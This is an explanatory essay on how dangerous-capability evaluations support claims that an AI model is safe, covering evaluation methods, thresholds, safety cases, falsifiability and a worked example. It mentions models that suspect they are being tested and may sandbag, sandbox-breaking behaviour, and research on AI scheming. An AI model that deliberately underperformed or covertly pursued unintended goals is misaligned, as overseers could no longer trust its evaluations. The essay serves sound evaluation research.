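# Dangerous-capability evaluations as evidence that an AI model is safe

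## What dangerous-capability evaluations are asked to prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers run these tests before they release a model. Outside bodies also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested leading models since November 2023, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

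Developers often cite a model's failures on dangerous-capability evaluations as evidence that it is safe. They reason that if the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, nobody will build one with its help. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from a test result, which shows what the model did on a particular occasion with particular prompts, to a safety claim, which covers everything that people might do with the model after release.

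### The main forms of evaluation

The cheapest form of evaluation is a question set. The UK AI Security Institute used two private sets for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. One set was in chemistry and the other in biology, and each had more than 280 open-ended questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024 and have pulled further ahead since. Question sets are quick to run and make it easy to compare models, but they mostly measure knowledge, and a person with a knowledgeable assistant may still be unable to do anything dangerous. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues made this point in a February 2026 paper, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*,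 which said that models are improving on biology benchmarks but it "remains unclear whether they uplift novice users".

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, usually in a simulated environment, and leaves it to work without help. The hardest cybersecurity example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what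 the models can do but not how the public versions would respond to the same task.

A human uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task, a difference called uplift. Researchers give one group access to the model and compare its results with those of a group that has the best tools available without it. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if, for example, one in five of the internet group had succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would mean that a little over half of the model group did. That is a large effect on writing protocols, but someone who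 can write a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model however they think will reveal most. Often they attack its safeguards, but they can also explore how much a skilled user could get out of it. Anthropic ran an exercise like this on Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its November 2026 model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Participants, some of them in expert teams, used the model on demanding scientific scenarios, one of which concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored the reports they wrote. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Someone worried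 about a finished weapon would look at the feasibility scores rather than the working days, which are more relevant to concerns about faster research.

### Threat models, thresholds and safety frameworks

To know which test results matter, testers need a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to cause which harm, and by which steps. For example, a novice who wants to make a known pathogen needs instructions, materials and enough practical skill to follow the instructions. If experts believe that a lack of practical skill stops most such people, the useful test is whether the AI model can make up for that lack, and a high score on factual questions is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

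The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a bottleneck assessment. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also describes a less demanding approach, in which developers compare a new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model is weaker in all areas, they may end the assessment there. A more demanding approach is to simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish, with and without the model, so that the result doesn't depend on having picked the right bottleneck.

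The threat model informs the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model at High, and even during development for a model at Critical.

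Developers set out these thresholds in published safety frameworks, along with what they will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to have the capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of these frameworks, in which the most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions for halting a release. Only seven state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. Magic's and xAI's frameworks have thresholds but no such statement. This seems a serious gap, since a threshold offers little protection if nobody tries hard to find out whether the model has reached it.

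The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not reached. A signatory will therefore always be claiming that its model is below some tier of risk, however capable the model becomes.

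### The safety case and its kinds of argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following a list of design rules was enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, emphasise that a safety case is an argument about outcomes. A list of the tests a developer ran does not qualify, nor does proof that the developer followed its own framework. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to explain why a model below the thresholds poses acceptably little risk.

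In their illustrative sketch, such an argument has to show that the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. A score on a question set falls far short of establishing that. Critics of safety cases in older industries argue that the cases can create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

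The argument that an AI model is safe usually takes one of three forms. The developer may make an inability claim, which is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm, whatever it or its user tries. The developer may accept that the model is capable enough but argue that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, will prevent the harm. Or it may argue that the model would not use its capabilities to cause harm. In practice, developers combine these arguments. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its mitigations would probably prevent a catastrophe.

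Dangerous-capability evaluations bear most directly on inability claims, which are the subject here. If a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, there is no need to argue that its safeguards or dispositions would prevent that harm. This is useful because UK AI Security Institute researchers have found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system they have tested, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

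### Why failures prove less than successes

It is much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. A model can do a task if at least one way of prompting and equipping it works, so one genuine success is proof. Showing that it can't do the task would require ruling out success with every prompt, every tool and every number of attempts within a user's reach, and testers only ever try some of these.

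A model can fail a dangerous-capability test for reasons other than lack of ability. The testers may have written poor prompts, supplied weak tools or stopped too soon. The model may have refused the request, in which case the result reflects its training more than its ability. The task may have been harder than the real attack, or hard in a different way. The model may also have recognised the test and held back. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its newest models voice suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model can suspect a test without sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and Anthropic's monitoring of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, found no instances of sandbagging. But suspecting a test is one of the conditions for sandbagging,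 so a low score from a suspicious model needs more supporting evidence.

A success is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the model can do what it did in the test, and causing harm in the world may take more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

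Developers can also discount a high score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a test of how well the model could run an influence campaign. A variant without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and the targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but the simulated targets would have been an equally good reason to doubt a low score.

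### From warning sign to grounds for release

Developers first presented these tests largely as a way to anticipate danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". METR's first comparison of the early frameworks, in August 2024, found that developers similarly planned to test whether a model was approaching a threshold and strengthen their protections if it was. Developers could also proceed if the model stayed below the threshold, so a negative result already worked as a kind of permission. Buhl and colleagues made this explicit later in 2024 by proposing that safety cases for current systems could use the inability argument implicit in the frameworks. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum was writing that capability assessments can "establish" that risk is sufficiently low.

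The change matters because a mistake now does more harm. When a test serves only as an early warning, a later test may catch a capability it misses before anyone relies on the result. But if the developer releases the model because it passed the test, the developer has declared it safe when it has the dangerous capability, and people are already using it.

As of late 2026, developers can no longer claim that their models lack the dangerous capabilities described by several of the thresholds they set. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. By November it had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic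 judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. For capabilities like these, developers now base the case for release on safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says its cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users.

The remaining inability claims concern the higher thresholds. OpenAI does not rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in biology, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a separate group of tests for that level. Anthropic judges that its models do not reach CB-2, the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. It held that judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

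Claims of this sort are probably harder to test than the ones that have lapsed. Few people could do the work, so there are few experts to compare a model with, and nobody can safely run the real task. It is also hard to predict how long a test will stay difficult. AISI, for example, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it. Unless a developer answers that question before the test, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

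## Stating a safety claim that a test could refute

"The model is safe" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify the harm, who is using the model or how much risk is acceptable, so a developer with a worrying result can always reply that the model is safe in the sense that matters. "The model cannot help build a weapon" specifies a harm, but not how much help counts. If it means no help at all, it is false of any model that knows chemistry, because even a chemistry textbook helps a little. If it means that the model does not help enough to matter, a developer that hasn't decided how much help would matter can decide after seeing the result.

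### Refutation and severe testing

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, no number of observations can logically prove a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. Popper built his account of science on this difference. Inability claims are usually universal. For example, "Nobody can break into this network with the model's help" covers every user, prompt and tool, so one break-in that depended on the model's help would refute it.

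Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of relativity met this standard because it predicted that massive bodies deflect light, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements could have shown that they don't. Psychoanalysis failed it, in Popper's view, because it could accommodate any human behaviour. He also wanted scientists to agree on the "criteria of refutation" beforehand. He thought Marxism showed the danger of not doing so. Its early predictions could be tested, but when they failed, its followers added assumptions until the theory fitted the facts.

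A developer can rescue a safety claim in the same way, by finding fault with every test on which the model does too well. The fault is sometimes real, and Popper accepted that bias or measurement error can make a result look like a refutation when it isn't, so in practice he did not treat a single contrary result as decisive. The best protection is probably for the developer to list, before the test, the faults that would make it discard a result, and to check low scores for them as well as high ones.

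A claim that a test could refute may still have faced only weak tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, holds that a claim has not passed a severe test if "little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it". Her 2025 article, also called *Severe Testing*, says that data support a claim only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. Suppose that, because of poor prompts, seven out of ten dangerous models would fail a cyber test. The test would then expose a false claim that a model lacks the capability only 30% of the time, so a low score would be weak support for that claim. Mayo notes that an honest attempt to find flaws is not enough if the method was unlikely to find them.

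Her example of a badly tested claim is that 90% of swans are white, when the only evidence is one white swan. That swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it doesn't rule out that only 30% or 60% are white. A developer makes a similar mistake if it shows that a model cannot carry out a whole cyberattack alone and infers that the model gives attackers no real help. The test has ruled out the most extreme alternative, but the model might still double an attacker's chances of success.

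Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whom Mayo is answering, do not accept her standard. They measure evidence by how probable the data are under one hypothesis compared with another, and they accept that this measure ignores how severe the test was. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because their measure still depends on how likely a dangerous model was to get a low score. With a weak test that is quite likely, so a low score is poor evidence of safety under either approach. The approaches differ more over facts about procedure, such as whether the testers stopped as soon as the results looked good. Anyone who relies on a developer's report would surely want to know that, which seems a good reason to adopt Mayo's standard here.

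Researchers have begun to test claims about software by trying to refute them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intended as a hypothesis, and proposes a test that would probably expose an algorithm that predicts something else. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability calls for the same kind of test, one that would probably reveal the capability if the model had it.

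### What it means for a model to have a capability

To refute the claim that a model can't do something, a tester needs to know what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an idea from philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

They don't assume that models have intentions. On their account, a model is trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, and a tester can check this by varying the question. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will also get the sum right, but its answer won't change with the numbers, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

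In the full definition, a model has a capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the tasks it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing among possible outputs. A model lacks the capability only if no such set exists.

This account also explains why a refusal shouldn't count as a failure. Harding and Sharadin would have testers discard any output where the model wasn't trying and judge it on the rest. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for attack code and gets the other five wrong, the testers have only five relevant results. Sandbagging is harder to handle because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. Harding and Sharadin concede that testers can't determine from behaviour alone what best explains an output, and may have to examine the model's internal workings.

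Other definitions would give different verdicts on the same model. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present if the model's average performance, across a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

Here *m* is the score of model *M* on question *q* with prompt *p*, and *τ* is the baseline. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with one prompt and never with nineteen others. Its average is 4.5%, which might well fall below the baseline, yet an attacker who found the right prompt would succeed 90% of the time. An average describes a model's typical behaviour, but a safety claim should use the model's score under the best conditions an attacker could plausibly find.

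How reliably a model must succeed at a task before it counts as capable has to depend on the harm. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's capability on a task by its probability of success within a computing budget, and sets a minimum probability to exclude lucky guesses. But for harmful tasks, one lucky success may be enough. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Harding and Sharadin accept that a single success may be a concern for some harmful capabilities.

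People may be able to do things with a model that the model can't do alone. Harding and Sharadin give the example of inexperienced programmers who use a model to create malware that it could not create unaided. A developer that wants to rule this out has to make a claim about people using the model, which is harder to test than a claim about the model alone.

### The parts of a refutable claim

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability must specify the system tested, the user's skill, the outcome, the comparison baseline, the success rate, the effort allowed, the conditions of use and the period of validity. If the developer leaves any of these out, it can reinterpret the claim after an unwelcome result.

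The system includes the software around the model as well as the model itself. The same model may be unable to attack anything when it can only write text, but able to when software lets it run commands and read the results. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how a model inside such software receives far more information and can take many more actions. The paper covers how models tend to behave, not their capabilities, but these differences plainly affect capabilities too. Harding and Sharadin go further and suggest treating a model with especially complex added software as a new model.

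The description should also cover safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to give the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. It warns that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only results with safeguards on, since users may later find a way round them. Anyone testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore switch the safeguards off.

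Academic papers often skip this step. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found that 52.5% made claims about what AI in general can do, rather than what a specific model can do. Some of these claims may rest on a broad range of leading models and others on a single weak one, but the audit did not code the two separately.

The user's skill and the outcome determine what the testers look for. A novice and a professional need different help, and a user who has practised with AI models will get more out of a new one. The outcome should be something an observer can check, such as control of a particular server. "A successful cyberattack" is too vague, because it could mean anything from guessing one password to shutting down a power station.

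Testers also need to know what users could have done without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with the model, and the model alone. Including the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its output. They measure uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

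Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that the smallest uplift that should cause concern is a ratio of 5 between performance with the model and performance without it. If performance is the share of people who succeed, this threshold could make a safety claim irrefutable. When 30% succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone succeeds with it, so no result could refute the claim that uplift is below 5. When nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite, which they treat as a warning of a new capability. For tasks that many people can do without the model, the difference between the two success rates is a safer measure.

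A success rate means little without a limit on effort, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts may succeed even if most of them fail. The limit should cover the user's time and the money spent running the model, and it should reflect the resources a real attacker could have.

The conditions of use include how people access the model and the obstacles they face. Users of a web application can usually change only their prompts, whereas people who download a model can also retrain it, so a claim tested through a web application may be false for a downloaded model. For cyberattacks, the conditions also include whether anyone is defending the network.

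Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Users share better prompts and build better tools after release, so a model may become more useful to an attacker even if the model itself does not change. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to include predictions about near-term performance, which would help to decide how long a claim should last.

### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder Labs, plans to release a small model called Larch. Larch is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so an inability claim about it is at least plausible. The draft announcement reads, "Larch does not give novices significant uplift in cyberattacks." Alder Labs could fill in the missing parts as follows.

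| Part of the claim | What Alder Labs fixes |
|---|---|
| System tested | Larch 1.0 with web search and a public program that lets it run commands; safeguards off |
| User's skill | Adults with at least a year of paid IT work but no training or job in computer security |
| Outcome | Administrator control of the server that manages all accounts on a simulated 30-machine company network |
| Comparison baseline | Similar people with web search and free security tools, but no AI model |
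| Success rate | Less than 10 percentage points above that of the comparison group |
| Effort allowed | 40 hours of work within two weeks and up to $1,000 of model use, with any number of attempts |
| Conditions of use | Paid online access, with no retraining; automatic monitoring on the network, but no human defenders |
| Period of validity | Six months from release, or until Alder Labs changes Larch or its tools, if sooner |

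The claim is now that, for six months after release, Larch will raise the rate at which such people take over the server by less than 10 percentage points. Several of these choices are debatable. Alder Labs defines "novice" as someone with some IT experience, which makes the test stricter than one using people who have never used a command line. It also bars the comparison group from using AI models. If that group could use a rival model as capable as Larch, uplift might be close to zero even if both models were dangerous. The 10-point limit is a judgment about acceptable risk, which Alder Labs would have to defend by estimating how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage they could do.

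Alder Labs also has to write down how it will interpret the result. The trial will give an estimate with a margin of error, usually a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. The trial supports the claim if the whole interval lies below 10 points and refutes it if the whole interval lies at or above 10 points. If only part of the interval lies below 10 points, the claim remains unproven, and Alder Labs commits not to use it as grounds for releasing Larch.

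The last rule prevents Alder Labs from treating a statistically insignificant difference as evidence that the uplift is below its limit. Suppose 9% of the people with Larch succeed and 3% of those without it do, a difference of 6 points with an interval from −1 to 13. Because the interval includes zero, Alder Labs could truthfully announce that it had found "no statistically significant difference". But the data are compatible with an uplift of 13 points, which is above its own limit. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data place the effect inside limits that the researchers chose beforehand, so a trial too small to detect anything can't pass as evidence of safety.

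The plan should list the faults that would void the trial whatever its result, such as a crash of the simulated network or secret use of AI by the comparison group. It should also set a limit on refusals. For example, if Larch refuses more than one request in twenty, Alder Labs will not count a low success rate as support for the claim.

Alder Labs could then preregister the plan by filing a dated copy before the trial starts. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state in their reports what would falsify their conclusions and whether they preregistered those conditions. Because a public plan might help attackers, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent reviewers check the methods first.

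Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does nothing to help readers judge how severe a test was if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it, as many plans allow. Nobody knows how many such departures there would be if researchers repeated the study many times, or therefore how often the procedure would lead to a wrong conclusion. This is a good objection to plans that allow open-ended changes. It applies less to Alder Labs, which has a short list of faults and could commit to running a new trial if anything else went wrong. Readers could also see, even from an imperfect plan, which result Alder Labs had agreed to treat as a refutation.

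### The wording of developers' thresholds

Developers' published thresholds leave many of these parts unspecified. In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues quoted OpenAI's commitment to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats. They also quoted Anthropic's pledge to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google's promise to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". The High and CB-1 thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic applied to their models in late 2026 still depend on terms like these, though CB-1 refers to people with a basic technical background rather than to novices.

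"Counterfactual" implies a comparison with what people could do without the model, but does not specify whether they would have a search engine, an expert friend or another AI model. "Novice" could describe a biology student or someone who has never entered a laboratory. Anthropic's "basic technical background" is narrower, but a software engineer and a laboratory technician might both qualify and would need very different help. None of the quoted phrases includes a success rate, a limit on effort or an expiry date.

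The word "significant" is a particular problem because it has two meanings. In ordinary English, a significant uplift is a large one, but in statistics it is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it can be tiny if the trial has enough participants. A developer that found a large but statistically uncertain uplift could call it "not significant", which would be correct in the statistical sense but wrong in the ordinary one.

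The wording of a capability threshold affects whether a trial can show that a model has crossed it. In a UK AI Security Institute trial, leading models made non-experts much better at writing laboratory protocols. Suppose the threshold is "meaningful help in creating a known threat". Someone who thinks most novices are held back by planning would say the models had crossed it, while someone who thinks the main barrier is laboratory skill would say the trial had not shown that. They could disagree even if they accepted every number in the study.

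A policy threshold has to last through several generations of models and tests, so it can't contain all the details of a trial. Those details fit better in the plan for each evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues ask that the eventual report state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it with a clear account of a weak test. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies currently test their commitments using incompatible tasks and scoring, so uplift that is "significant" at one company may not be at another. Safety cases can also leave important terms undefined, as one published by Google DeepMind does with "severe harm".

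### Whether precise claims miss the real danger

A developer could follow all of this advice and still mislead people. Larch might give little help to IT workers attacking one simulated network but a great deal to experienced criminals, or to fraudsters who never attack a network. The more parts a claim fixes, the fewer situations it covers, and a developer that chooses those parts can choose them so that its model will pass. In the extreme case, the claim becomes just a description of the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) counts claims about the absence of a concerning capability "under a stated evaluation regime" as safety claims. If that qualification means only that the model failed the developer's own tests, the claim is precise but nearly useless to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

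This objection is serious, and Buhl and colleagues regard justifying the choice of capabilities and thresholds as a core challenge for inability arguments. But the vague claim only appears to cover those other dangers. Alder Labs' original announcement seemed to cover many kinds of cyberattack, yet its trial would have been just as narrow. When a developer writes out the parts of the claim, an outsider can see that experienced criminals are missing and ask for a claim about them.

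Alder Labs could respond with a set of claims, including one about professional attackers and one about Larch working alone. It could also choose more demanding conditions, so that one result covers several cases. If professionals almost always fail with Larch's help, novices will almost certainly fail too. This reasoning doesn't apply to uplift, because a model may help professionals only a little and still help novices a lot. Alder Labs would also need to argue that its claims cover the realistic routes to harm, which no test result can establish on its own.

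The reply is weaker for the highest thresholds. Harding and Sharadin suggest that some capabilities may never have a good test with success conditions fixed in advance. Their examples include making new scientific discoveries, which most people can't do, and synthesising novel pathogens, which would be dangerous to test. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns developing novel weapons, has both problems.

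Even so, a developer can commit in advance to how it will interpret less direct evidence. For example, before its expert exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have announced that it would treat the model as having reached CB-2 if even one report scored 6 or more out of 10 for feasibility. Experts might have disputed the threshold, but they would have known what result Anthropic would accept as evidence against its claim.

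## How an inability argument runs from threat to test result

Even when a claim is precise and its test is agreed, someone still has to argue that the test result holds in the real world. The Larch trial takes place on a simulated network, and its result matters only if it also holds for real ones. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote out this connecting argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, an outline that developers can fill in with their own models and results. They call it a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could turn out to be false. But AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* notes that writing the argument down makes it easier to see where people disagree.

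### The steps and their assumptions

Goemans and colleagues get from a broad claim to a test in two ways. They split the claim into narrower ones, such as one for each type of attack, or replace it with one that is easier to test, so that "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model fails this set of tasks". Even if nobody disputes the test results, the argument fails if the narrower claims don't cover the whole of the original or if the substitute isn't close enough to it.

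In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions that developers usually leave unstated when they argue from test results that a model is safe. Three apply to existing models: the testers have considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the tests have elicited the model's full abilities. Each assumption is needed at a different step of the template.

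The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. The argument therefore depends on somebody else to decide how much risk is tolerable. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which don't. This division covers every attack by definition, but any attack the developer failed to imagine ends up in the novel category, and testers can't write a test for it.

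For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models (much the same as threat models), each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as capably as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues let the developer concentrate on the risk models that require the least sophisticated skills instead of testing every one, because an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes starting instead with the most severe outcomes, identified partly from past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack. A developer probably needs both approaches, since the easiest attack may do little damage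 and the most damaging one may be far too difficult to carry out.

The inference at this step depends on Barnett and Thiergart's assumption that the developer has considered every relevant threat. Testing only the easiest risk models also assumes that what is easy for people is easy for AI. That isn't always true. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard.

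Whether a task is easy also depends on the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, describes how researchers used AI to design bacteriophages, tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable ones. The work required expert researchers, specially trained models and a laboratory. A trial with novices would probably have found little uplift from those models, even though experts gained a great deal.

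Each risk model requires certain capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the template's example. Testers can't have an AI model attack a real power station, so they measure these capabilities with proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The developer also sets a threshold score, ideally by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals. Relying on proxy tasks depends on what Barnett and Thiergart call proxy task validity, meaning that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one either.

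The developer then picks a form of evaluation, justifies the choice, and shows that the model scored below the threshold. This step assumes adequate elicitation, meaning that the testers drew as much capability from the model as a real attacker could.

If all the assumptions hold, the low score shows that the model lacks the capability, which rules out the risk model. Ruling out the easiest risk models then supports the claim about conventional attacks as a whole. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. Suppose the argument rests on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so an undisputed test result may support the safety claim much less strongly than it seems to. The remaining 41% is not the chance that the model is dangerous,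 because the model could be safe even if an assumption is false.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They think developers could in principle justify the assumptions about misuse by people, if testers understand the threats as well as attackers do, but they see no clear way to justify the ones about AI systems that act on their own. They want regulators to make developers publish each assumption with its justification, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Many developers would resist the halt, but the case for publishing the assumptions is much easier to accept, because a developer has to identify its assumptions before it can check them.

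### When one missing prerequisite is enough

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes most dangerous-capability evaluations as having four steps, though testers rarely spell out all of them. Testers first draw a loop-free graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows showing which simpler capabilities the complex ones depend on. They then choose tasks that measure those capabilities, estimate the model's probability of success on each task, and combine the estimates into an overall probability.

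Some prerequisites in such a graph are alternatives, while others are necessary. An attacker might get into a company network by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by exploiting a flaw in the company's software. A model that can't write a convincing email might still exploit the flaw, so its failure blocks only one pathway. But if both pathways then require moving from the first machine to the server that manages accounts, a model that can't make that move will fail however it got in.

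For a pathway on which every step is necessary, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model completes step *i*, given that it has completed the steps before it. Then:

$$P(\text{pathway}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n \leq \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n)$$

If the model completes one step only 1% of the time, it can't complete the pathway more than 1% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. Testers could therefore test one step thoroughly to show that a pathway is blocked. When there are several pathways, the probability that the model completes at least one is no greater than the sum of the limits for each. A pathway missing from the graph adds an unknown amount to that sum, so Balesni and colleagues assume that the graph is complete. They acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for making sure that it is.

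Failure at a necessary step blocks the pathway only if nobody else can complete that step. CSIS compares an attacker's skills and resources to a ladder with some rungs missing, and AI may add only those rungs. The help can also come from another AI model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used the progress another had already made in attacking a system. Testing either model alone could have missed this.

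Occasionally, one capability may be necessary for a whole class of harms. Balesni and colleagues study scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They treat the ability to think of scheming and carry it out as a prerequisite for every harm that scheming could cause, so a developer that showed a model lacked this ability wouldn't need to test for each harm separately. They acknowledge an exception, in which somebody trains a model to carry out a harmful plan it could not have devised itself.

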